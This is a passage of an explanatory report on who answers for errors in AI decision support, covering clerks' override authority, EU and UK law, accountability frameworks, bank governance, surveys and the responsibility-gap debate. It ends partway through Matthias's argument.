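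Front-line staff should get more authority over some errors and less responsibility for others. A clerk can see when a payslip in the file contradicts the income used for the score, so she should have the authority to correct the result and some responsibility for checking. If the model undervalues every household with a prepayment meter, the manager who can have it changed is responsible, and the clerk's role is to report the cases she recognises.

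Where clerks' overrides do more harm than good, the town could require a second review instead of forbidding overrides. A clerk who disagrees with a recommendation would send the application to a colleague, who would decide it without seeing the score or the clerk's opinion. In the case where clerks catch 30 errors but want to overturn 38 correct recommendations, letting them override freely produces 8 fewer right decisions than following every recommendation. If the colleague confirms 25 of the 30 good overrides and only 8 of the 38 bad ones, the town instead gains 17 right decisions. At 30 minutes each, the 68 reviews would take 34 hours, or two hours for each right decision gained.

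## What does the law require of organisations that use decision support?

The law limits the town hall's choice between giving its clerks more authority and giving them less responsibility. If the town hall is in the European Union, several laws require it to involve people in important decisions. Most of these laws make the organisation liable as a whole and let it choose who does the work. A few require certain employees to have authority, but hardly any make a particular employee responsible for the outcome.

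### What the AI Act asks of providers

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and many systems for hiring and managing staff, judging creditworthiness and deciding who may receive essential public benefits. The heating allowance software would probably be classed as high-risk.

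Article 14 obliges the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The provider builds in the measures they need or tells the deployer which ones to put in place. According to Gaube and colleagues, this oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards have been applied.

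Article 14 requires the vendor to supply an override button, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to use it. A team leader might still tell his clerks not to press it.

Article 17 requires a provider to have a quality management system that includes an accountability framework, which sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The framework has to cover duties such as monitoring the product after its sale, reporting serious incidents and keeping records. The provider would therefore have to write down whose job it is to notice that the model has gone wrong. Article 17 lets the provider decide who that is, unlike regimes that name individual executives.

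This is the closest the AI Act comes to assigning responsibility to people, but it applies only to the provider's staff. The town has no equivalent duty to write down its managers' responsibilities.

### What it asks of deployers

Deployers' main duty, under Article 26, is to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support those people. This addresses two of the causes of responsibility gaps, missing knowledge and missing authority. But Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the town could assign oversight to the clerk, the team leader or somebody in the IT unit.

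Gaube and colleagues describe how an organisation can spread oversight over several people, each with an explicit task. An operator checks single outputs, an expert reviews borderline cases, developers watch how the system behaves over time, and a compliance officer monitors whether front-line staff and developers are communicating. The AI Act would allow the town to divide oversight this way or to assign it to the clerk alone, provided she had the training, authority and support to oversee the system.

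An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies Article 26. Like VerA's map, a chart leaves out knowledge and time.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor how the system operates, to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and to tell the provider. The town would therefore have to do the monitoring that nobody did in the earlier example of rising fuel prices, though the provider's instructions would partly determine how closely. The duty falls on the town, which would still have to assign the monitoring to someone.

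Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Under Article 27, the assessment must describe how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints. A town could prepare this assessment using a map like the one in the housing-benefit example.

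### Which duties apply in December 2026?

Almost none of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. Its stated reason was that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. One of the missing standards has since come out. According to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), dated the day the amendments were published, it helps providers set up the quality management system that Article 17 requires.

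| Duty | Who has it | What it settles inside the organisation | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | Makes authority technically possible | 2 December 2027 |
| Accountability framework (Article 17) | Provider | Responsibilities of the provider's managers and staff | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight by competent people (Article 26) | Deployer | Who has the task, and that they have authority | 2 December 2027 |
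| Rights assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers | A description of governance, but no fixed roles | 2 December 2027 |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Both | Support for staff knowledge | Already, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Explanation of decisions (Article 86) | Deployer | Nothing, since the organisation as a whole must explain | Formally since 2 August 2026 |

The 2027 date applies to uses such as recruitment, credit and public benefits. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

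Organisations used to have to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but under the amended text they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The measures must still take account of the context in which staff use the system. A town that offered its clerks a sensible course would probably comply, even if some clerks still could not recognise a doubtful score.

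Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system's output for a decision that significantly affects them. The amendments did not postpone this right, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a refused applicant probably could not use it today.

Systems put on the market before the new date are also exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers later copies of the same model. For example, if a vendor sells its first credit-scoring system in October 2027, a bank that buys an identical copy in 2029 would not have to assign trained overseers under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

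Once the duties apply, authorities can fine organisations that break them. The AI Act does not provide for fines on the clerk or the team leader for a failure of oversight, unless one of them is the provider or deployer.

### When is a score already a decision?

The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the delay to the AI Act does not affect it. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

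In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for organisations that use decision support to argue that a person made the decision and that Article 22 of the GDPR therefore does not apply.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described the method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

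The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice also reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted, organisations could avoid Article 22 by having one organisation calculate the score and another make the final decision.

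A human signature is therefore no longer enough to show that a person made the decision. A court can ask how far the score determined the result, which is close to the distinction between formal and real authority. The town could argue that the clerk herself decided the 12 files she examines each day, but it would have much more trouble arguing this for the 28 she only signs.

The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The clerk's override rate cannot establish whether she relies strongly on the score, because it does not show how many files she examined. More useful evidence would include how long she spends on a file, what she can see besides the score, and what happens to her if she overrides it.

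SCHUFA was about a score that passed from one company to another, but Austria's highest administrative court applied the same reasoning within a single organisation. Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, it annulled the first ruling in favour of the AMS because the lower court had not established how far the profile would determine advisers' decisions. The 2025 ruling therefore dealt at length with how advisers worked.

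If Article 22 applies to the heating allowance, the town will probably need a law that authorises automated decisions and protects applicants. To stay outside Article 22, the town has to make sure that its clerks really decide. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that human review should be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

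Article 22 gives organisations a reason to strengthen their reviewers, but it does not specify whom to choose or protect anyone who overrides a score. Liability rests with the organisation that controls the data. Article 22 also gives organisations a reason to make weak review look strong, for example by requiring the clerk to tick a box saying that she has considered all the circumstances. A regulator who checked only that form would conclude that a person had decided every case, even if the review was weak.

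### Stronger rules for platform work

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 sets much more specific rules for people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. It covers systems that support decisions as well as those that take them. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee the effects of these systems on workers. These staff must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss them, discipline them or otherwise treat them badly for doing this job.

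The directive goes further than Article 26 of the AI Act by requiring enough staff, an explicit power to override and protection from reprisal. It assigns both tasks and authority, although the platform still chooses the people and remains liable for the result.

Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account. The worker is entitled to written reasons, a contact person to discuss the decision with and, on request, a review with a reply within two weeks. But a person can make that decision without examining the case. If a platform employed one person to confirm 400 suspensions in a seven-hour day, that person would have about a minute for each. The worker's best argument would then be that the platform had too few staff for effective oversight.

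Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, together with workers' representatives. If they find that decisions have infringed workers' rights, they must take steps to prevent further infringements, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it.

Evaluating a system across many workers can reveal faults that a single courier would struggle to prove. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe a 2020 case in which a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike.

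### National law after the deadline

A directive needs national laws to put it into effect, and the deadline for these was 2 December 2026. Of the 27 member states, 23 missed it, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists the four that met it as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus had laws on the employment status of platform workers.

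On the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli found that Germany was among eight countries that had not even published a draft. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, report that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had urged the federal government to present one and suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher support this requirement because they see subcontracting as a structural problem in the industry. A subcontractor that formally employs a courier may have no control over the platform's app that directs her work.

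If a country is late in adopting the directive into national law, a courier generally cannot enforce it against a private platform. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot create a right that contradicts national rules. The Commission can take the government to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany 34 million euros in 2025 for adopting whistleblower protection rules late. Such fines go to the EU budget rather than to couriers.

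Platforms must still obey other laws. Simet and Bacciarelli note that Dutch regulators fined Uber 825 million euros in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. A fine that large gives a company a strong reason to reorganise its oversight, but it does not determine which employees should have the power to stop wrongful suspensions.

### Works councils in Germany and Austria

In Germany and Austria, employees of a private company, such as a bank, can use their elected works council to influence a decision support system before the company introduces it. Public offices such as town halls have staff councils under separate laws.

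Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, a German works council has a right of co-determination over the introduction and use of technical equipment that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any equipment that could be used for monitoring. An employer may not introduce such a system without the works council's agreement. If they fail to agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

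Amendments in 2021 added rights specific to AI. An employer must inform the works council in good time when it plans to use AI in working procedures. If the works council has to assess an AI system, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, so the works council does not have to argue that it needs one. The works council also keeps its say over guidelines for selecting staff even if an AI system draws them up.

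The right to co-determination depends on whether the employer can monitor its staff. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not access the records and so could not use them for monitoring.

In Austria, the works council's power over a system depends on how intrusive the system is. Under section 96 of the Labour Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's consent for systems that monitor staff in a way that affects human dignity, and nobody can overrule a refusal. Section 96a also requires consent for less intrusive systems that process employees' personal data, but a conciliation board can grant it instead. The works council can ask what personal data the employer records automatically and how it uses them.

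These laws give the works council authority that individual clerks rarely have. They do not make the council responsible for the system's errors, but its agreement with the employer can assign tasks and powers more precisely than any of the statutes do. A bank's agreement could give staff 30 minutes for a doubtful application, name the manager who must answer their reports, and rule out discipline for overrides made in good faith.

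To check whether employees are really reviewing recommendations, a bank needs records of how long they spend on each one and how often they override it. The same records also measure each employee's performance, so the works council may object to them. A reasonable compromise would be to report figures for whole teams and open individual records only under agreed conditions, although a team average can hide one person who approves everything.

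Customers have less to gain directly from these laws because a works council represents employees. An organisation might not need the council's consent to use a credit model that discriminates against borrowers if the model records nothing about the staff who use it.

In *Algorithmisches Management*, a position paper for the Vienna Chamber of Labour, Fülöp (2025) argues that gaps between the GDPR, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive weaken co-determination. The directive covers only platforms, and the AI Act covers only systems that count as AI. Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic that people had specified in advance, so it would probably have fallen outside the AI Act. The Chamber represents employees and wants a new directive that would give their representatives a veto. Fülöp concedes that many problems come less from missing laws than from poor enforcement, because data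 protection authorities and labour inspectorates lack money and staff.

### The United Kingdom's different approach

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

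Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. This is similar to the question in SCHUFA, but the answer matters less under the Act. An EU bank whose staff merely approve scores may be breaking a prohibition unless an exception applies, whereas a British bank would usually have to offer the safeguards.

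This moves the human work from before the decision to after it. British organisations need someone to deal with challenges, but the Act lets them choose who and makes the organisation liable if nobody does it properly. The safeguards may change nothing for a person who never complains. But an organisation that admits it has automated a decision may be easier to hold to account than one that has a clerk sign everything.

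### Explaining a decision with the vendor's evidence

Even an organisation that accepts its legal duties may lack the evidence to carry them out. Piernot and Ana Jankov point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds that produced a particular result. Different suppliers may hold these records, or nobody may have kept them.

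Suppose the town refuses an application in March because it scored 44, below the threshold of 50. The vendor updates the model in June. The applicant complains in September, and the town runs her details through the system again and gets 53. Unless someone recorded the model version and the data used in March, the town cannot tell whether the first score was an error, whether the update changed the result, or whether somebody has corrected her file since.

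The AI Act only partly solves this. *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, explains that the deployer must give the explanation, even when a person took the decision, while the provider supplies information through its instructions for use. Those instructions may describe how the model works in general without showing what happened in a particular case. Deployers will also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control, which may be very few if the vendor hosts the system.

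The 2026 amendments strengthened cooperation between companies, but mostly for the benefit of providers. If a company changes a system so much that it becomes the legal provider, the original provider must give it documentation, warnings of known faults and technical access for testing. A town that uses the system as sold has no such right. The Act also protects trade secrets in these exchanges, according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

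The Court of Justice recognised in SCHUFA that if Article 22 covered only the bank, the borrower would have to ask for an explanation from an organisation that generally did not have the information. By treating the score as a decision, the Court let her ask the company that had produced it. This helps where the vendor calculates scores as a controller of the data in its own right, but less where it only processes data on the town's instructions, because the town remains the controller.

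In February 2025 the Court went further in a case against the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

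The town should therefore settle access to evidence in the contract, by requiring the vendor to record the model version, inputs, score and threshold for each decision and to keep these records at least until the deadline for appeals has passed. If the town discovers too late that the records are missing, it can have an experienced clerk decide the application again without the score and give reasons for the new decision. The applicant would then get a decision that somebody can explain, but the town would still not know why the system refused her in March or whether it refused others for the same reason.

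## How do accountability frameworks assign responsibility to managers and executives?

The laws on decision support mostly bind the organisation and let it choose who does the work. Accountability frameworks are meant to help with that choice. Some are voluntary and call for a written record of who has which role. Others, in banking and government, require one person to be accountable for a system or the part of the business that uses it.

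### What NIST and ISO ask organisations to write down

In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which has four functions. Map, Measure and Manage cover identifying a system's risks, testing for them and acting on the results, while Govern covers the organisation itself. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* that the framework calls for documented responsibilities, continuing review and executive accountability.

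Under Govern, an organisation documents who deals with AI risks and how they communicate, and its executives take responsibility for decisions about those risks. It also distinguishes between the roles of working with a system and overseeing it. A town hall, for example, would have to specify whether its clerk only uses the scores or is also supposed to notice when they go wrong. The organisation also needs a plan in case a high-risk system or data source from an outside supplier fails.

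NIST's Manage function asks organisations to assign responsibility for overriding or switching off a system whose results don't fit its intended use. A town that followed only the Govern function could therefore assign many responsibilities without authorising anyone to switch the system off. NIST also doesn't specify which executive is responsible, so a town could make "the leadership team" responsible for AI risk without telling the clerk whom to phone.

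ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, is also voluntary, but an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. It explicitly requires top management to assign authority as well as responsibility for the relevant roles, and to tell staff about both. Someone must have the responsibility and authority to ensure that the organisation's AI management system meets the standard, and to report to top management on how well it works. The standard also lists controls, such as a process for reporting concerns and a division of responsibilities with suppliers, but an organisation can leave out a control if it justifies this in writing.

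BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) points out that the standard does not require a dedicated AI executive. One bank could give the role to its chief risk officer and another to its head of data. BSI sells training in the standard, so it has a commercial interest in recommending the standard.

A certificate shows that an auditor accepted how the organisation manages AI, not that the AI's scores are right. The audit itself may also be less strict than it looks. In McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), *Trust and Transparency in AI*, professionals in Ireland and the UK described bonuses that depended on passing audits, and auditors who discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report. These complaints were about existing certifications, such as those for information security, and only two of the 15 people interviewed mentioned financial pressure on auditors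 to approve. But companies also pay the auditors who certify them under ISO/IEC 42001, so the same conflict of interest could arise.

### Three lines, and the people behind a bank's models

The three lines model separates the people who run a business from those who check it. The Institute of Internal Auditors published it in 2020 as an update of the older "three lines of defence" model. Units in the first line deliver a product or service and manage its risks. Specialists in the second line, for example in risk or compliance, advise and challenge the first. The third line, internal audit, is independent of management and tells the board whether the other two are doing their work.

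In a bank that uses software to recommend whether to approve loans, the lending division is the first line. The risk function might test whether the model underestimates the incomes of self-employed people. Internal audit would check whether the risk function was competent to run this test and whether anyone acted on the result. If the test finds a fault, the lending division still has to deal with it, because the first line remains responsible for managing the risk.

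The model works badly if each line relies on the others. The lending division may take the risk function's silence as approval, while the risk function assumes that the lenders know their own customers. The two Australian departments behind Robodebt relied on each other in much the same way.

In their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, American bank regulators distinguished between a model's owners, developers and validators. The owner, usually in a business unit, is accountable for the model's use and performance. Developers build, test and document the model. Validators check it and should have no stake in whether it passes. The guidance said that effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence. If validators lack influence, the bank can ignore the faults they find.

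On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators, including the OCC, replaced the 2011 letter with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as risk-based, so a bank can spend less effort on models that could do little damage. The guidance still emphasises clear accountability, independent challenge and oversight of vendors, according to a summary in RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

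The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, as the consultancy Patomak notes in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore calls for clear accountability for a conventional credit score, but not for a language model that summarises the applicant's file for the loan officer. The summary may influence the officer as much as the score does, so a sensible bank would name an owner for both.

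### Regimes that name a person

The UK introduced its Senior Managers regime for banks in 2016, after regulators struggled to hold individual bankers to account for the financial crisis. A parliamentary commission had found that senior executives knew they would not be punished for what they could not see, and so "promptly donned the blindfolds". The regime now also covers insurers and most other financial firms.

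Before a senior manager in a bank can start work, a regulator has to approve her. The bank submits a statement of what she is responsible for, and keeps a map showing how all its senior managers' responsibilities fit together. A regulator can then take action against her personally if it proves three things:

1. The bank broke a regulatory requirement.
2. She was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which this happened.
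3. She did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take.

Under the third condition, she is not automatically liable for every error in her area. The government had planned to make senior managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped this requirement before the regime began. Proposals from July 2025 to simplify the regime left the basic duty in place.

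A senior manager can delegate work, but she has to choose a suitable person and oversee what that person does. She also has to oversee suppliers. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the outsourced work. He had accepted the supplier's assurances that the platform was ready without checking them well enough.

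The regime has no separate role for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2024 that existing roles cover it, so the executive in charge of technology and the head of a business area may each be responsible for part of the same system. The Prudential Regulation Authority is more specific about model risk. It expects banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital requirements to give one senior manager overall responsibility for managing the risk from all their models.

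Governments have adopted weaker versions of this idea for their own systems. Australia's policy on AI in government, which took effect in September 2024, first required each agency to name an accountable official. This official had to ensure that the agency carried out the policy but was not automatically responsible for any particular system, so an agency could comply without making anyone responsible for a faulty score. Since December 2025, a second version of the policy has also required an accountable owner for each use of AI that meets certain criteria, such as a risk of serious harm.

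Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that support an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is responsible for meeting the directive's requirements, unless the head of the department names someone else. That person must publish an assessment of the system's impact before it goes into use, monitor its results and make sure people can challenge decisions. At the two highest of the four impact levels, a person must make the final decision.

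Canada sensibly assigns responsibility to the person who runs a programme, because that person usually controls its staff, budget and contracts. But neither government has an outside regulator that can fine this official, so she answers mostly to her own superiors.

### One faulty recommendation in a British bank

Suppose a self-employed florist who earns £36,000 a year applies to a British bank for a loan. In January the vendor updated the bank's software, which now treats three months' income as a full year's when applicants upload quarterly accounts. The software puts her income at £9,000 and recommends refusal, and a loan officer signs the decision.

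| Person or group | What they must do | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Compare the accounts with the score, and report the error if she sees it | Her manager |
| Model owner in the lending division | Find the other applicants affected and get the vendor to repair the fault | Head of lending |
| Validator in the risk function | Test the repair and find out why earlier tests missed the fault | Chief risk officer |
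| Head of lending, an approved senior manager | Decide whether to suspend the recommendations and reopen old refusals | Chief executive, board and regulators |
| Internal audit | Check whether the lending division and the risk function did their work | Board |
| The bank | Correct the decision and make up for any loss | The florist, the Financial Ombudsman Service and regulators |

The florist can complain to the bank without knowing who made the mistake, and if its answer is unsatisfactory she can go to the ombudsman, who can order the bank to compensate her. The loan officer could also be held responsible, because conduct rules require nearly all bank staff to work with due skill, care and diligence. If the officer had the accounts open and ten minutes to read them, she should have noticed the mistake.

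Whether the head of lending is personally at fault depends on what she did before and after the error. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 120 people a month, and she learns of this from a report on 1 February. She had required tests of every update, and she suspends the recommendations within two days, after about eight more wrongful refusals. The bank may have broken a rule, but the FCA would find it hard to prove that she failed to take reasonable steps.

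If she instead waits until 1 July because a suspension would slow lending, the software wrongly refuses another 600 people. The FCA would then have a much stronger case. It might also have one if no report reached her, provided it could show that a reasonable head of lending would have set up a way for loan officers to report such faults.

The regime could still fail if the head of lending and the executive in charge of technology each leave the update to the other. The bank's map of responsibilities should show which of them is responsible, but only if whoever drew it up considered vendor updates.

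### What organisations do in practice

Many organisations have not settled who is responsible for what. McCormack and colleagues interviewed 15 people in AI-related jobs at organisations that already used AI in their core business. Ten described departments that worked in isolation, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Compliance teams were often cut off from operations. Some departments thought another department should ensure their compliance, especially when this meant maintaining documents.

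The participants disagreed about who was responsible for a system's trustworthiness. Some were certain it was the provider, meaning whoever had built the parts or supplied the data. Others thought development was too fragmented for a clear answer. Those in marketing or business development tended to look to providers or compliance departments, while technical staff talked more about weaknesses in the systems themselves. Ten participants said they had to take other companies' compliance on trust. Some organisations had responded by setting up steering committees with members from several departments.

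McCormack and colleagues recruited the participants through their own professional networks, and almost half of them worked for companies that sell software as an online service, so the interviews do not show how common such confusion is.

Surveys from 2026 are much larger, but most of their sponsors have something to sell. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey by IANS, which sells security advice, and Artico Search, an executive recruitment firm. *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong* (Kervin, 2026) covers another by 8x8, a business communications company. ISACA, a professional association that sells training and certificates to auditors and security staff, polled people in its field. Pearl Meyer, which advises companies on executive pay and leadership, surveyed executives and board members, according to Fortune (2026).

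| Sponsor | Who answered | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico Search | 514 chief information security officers | Who has primary accountability for AI governance? | Varies with company size; 15–19% say no single executive |
| 8x8 | More than 2,500 technology executives | Who is held accountable for AI errors? | Chief information officer, 52% |
| ISACA | More than 3,400 specialists in audit, security, privacy and related fields | Who is ultimately responsible? | Board or executives, 28%; chief information or technology officer, 18%; don't know, 20% |
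| Pearl Meyer | 108 executives and board members | Who is responsible for leading AI, or accountable for AI strategy? | 90% of board members name top executives and their direct reports; executives are split |

These results are more compatible than they seem, because a chief information officer may take the blame for errors while the chief executive is accountable for strategy. The answers also depend on who is asked. Board members mostly named the top executives below them. In Pearl Meyer's later survey, 53 percent of board members said it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI, compared with 34 percent of top executives, according to *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026).

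Hinton reports that in companies with revenue of at least $10 billion, a chief AI officer or head of AI was most often responsible for AI governance, at 22 percent, followed by the chief information officer at 18 percent. Only 73 people from such companies answered, so the difference is about three people, which is too small to mean much. The difference between the two groups of smaller companies is clearer. Security chiefs were responsible for AI governance in 26 percent of companies with revenue under $1 billion, but in only 11 percent of those between $1 billion and $10 billion, where the chief information officer was the most common choice at 38 percent.

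Several surveys suggest that the person blamed often lacks control. Samuel Wilson, the head of 8x8, told CIO Dive that chief information officers often cannot see all the AI tools their company uses and do not choose the vendors. Two-thirds of the 2,000 technology executives in an IBM survey said they had to take responsibility for AI systems they could not realistically supervise, according to ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*. This looks like the clerk's problem at a higher level. But executives benefit from saying they need more control, and IBM sells AI and consulting to the companies that might give it to them.

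ISACA's poll asked specialists how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Thirty-two percent thought they could do it within an hour, but 56 percent did not know, even though these specialists would probably have to help in an emergency. Some of those who didn't know may work in another department, so the poll does not show that over half of organisations are unable to stop their systems.

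In another IBM survey, of 3,221 executives in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, four in five said that an AI incident had reached their board or top management in the past year. Of these, 40 percent said their organisation had changed its AI policy in response. Nordqvist rightly warns that the other organisations may have solved the problem differently, for example by retraining staff or repairing the software.

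None of these surveys was specifically about decision support, and 8x8's was partly about AI agents that act by themselves. They are better evidence of confusion about AI in general than of who answers for a faulty recommendation.

### Can more rules leave an organisation with less control?

An organisation that follows all these frameworks will have many more people involved in each system. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that this can backfire. As regulation grows and AI becomes more complex, an organisation may look better governed while losing its ability to control what its systems do. He describes four ways in which this could happen:

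- **Authority fragments.** Legal, compliance, risk, security and technology departments each get a share of the decision, and nobody can make it alone.
- **Governance becomes symbolic.** The organisation sets up an ethics committee to satisfy regulators and investors but gives it no veto.
- **Control moves outside.** The organisation buys systems and compliance tools from vendors, who then control the updates.
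- **Authority is paralysed.** People who could intervene wait for approval or fear liability, so the organisation reacts too slowly.

Earlier theories held that formal rules can become detached from what people do. Frimpong goes further and claims that adding rules actively weakens control.

The third and fourth points are easy to illustrate with the bank, but the fourth depends on how it arranges its approvals. Suppose five departments must all agree before the bank can suspend its loan software, and each has a 90 percent chance of agreeing when a suspension is justified. If they judge independently, the chance that all five agree is

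0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

A single owner with the same judgement would suspend the software 90 percent of the time when it was justified, and probably sooner. If any one of the five departments could suspend it alone, a justified suspension would be almost certain, but false alarms would also be more common. If each department had a 5 percent chance of wanting an unjustified suspension, at least one would order it about 23 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵), compared with 5 percent for the single owner. Adding departments therefore makes the bank slower to suspend the software if all must consent, but faster if any one can act alone.

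Nobody has tested the hypothesis. Frimpong builds it from existing theory and research, offers six propositions for others to examine, and says he does not expect inversion in every organisation. He cites evidence that people in AI governance roles often only give advice, but this does not show that regulation weakened them, because they might have had even less influence without it. Banks and hospitals have both strict rules and complicated vendor systems, so researchers who found weak control there could not easily tell which had caused it.

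There is little support for the hypothesis in the existing evidence. McCormack and colleagues found isolated departments, but they also cite research that attributes such isolation mainly to the nature of people's tasks, which would differ even without regulation. In the IANS survey, 21 percent of the largest companies had fully set up a board committee on responsible AI, compared with 9 percent of smaller ones. Yet the share with no single accountable executive was about the same in companies of every size. If more formal governance regularly scattered responsibility, one might expect that share to be higher in the largest companies, though an accountable executive may not have control.

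A better test could use the American guidance on models, which is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Researchers could compare banks just above and just below that threshold, which should otherwise be similar, and measure how long each takes to stop a faulty model in an exercise. The comparison would be rough because the threshold is only approximate.

The argument for naming a single owner is that it avoids overlapping roles, lets staff know where to send a report, and gives that person a reason to ask questions before anything goes wrong. BSI argues that a named person brings clarity, consistency and direction, whatever their title. But it acknowledges that there is little evidence that any one arrangement, from a chief AI officer to a governance council, works better than the others or prevents more failures.

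Making someone accountable without giving them authority can also make them a scapegoat. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports experts' warnings that, unless security chiefs' authority matches their accountability, companies could blame them for incidents they cannot prevent. The Senior Managers regime offers some protection because a regulator has to consider what a manager could reasonably have done, but it does not require an employer to do the same when deciding whom to dismiss.

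Frimpong himself recommends clear operational ownership, concentrated veto power, access to technical information and stronger rights to audit vendors, which is close to the case for a named owner. He says he is not arguing against regulation, and the Senior Managers regime is a regulation that concentrates responsibility. His argument therefore applies less to rules in general than to rules that add committees and documents without giving anyone the power to act.

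A named owner in the bank's lending division should be able to suspend the loan software's recommendations without anyone's approval. The risk function should have the same power, in case the owner is on holiday or reluctant to admit a fault in a system she chose. An unjustified suspension would do little harm, since loan officers could decide applications by hand for a few days. Restarting the software could require both to agree, because by then they would have time to look at the evidence.

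## Can a responsibility gap remain when every role has been assigned?

A bank or town hall could give its software a named owner with the power to suspend it and still refuse an eligible applicant through no fault that anyone can find. Philosophers disagree about whether somebody must be responsible for such an error. Some think learning software makes a responsibility gap unavoidable, while others think the gap is an illusion.

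### Matthias's argument

The debate began with Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), whose argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone meets this condition. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she is responsible if it works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
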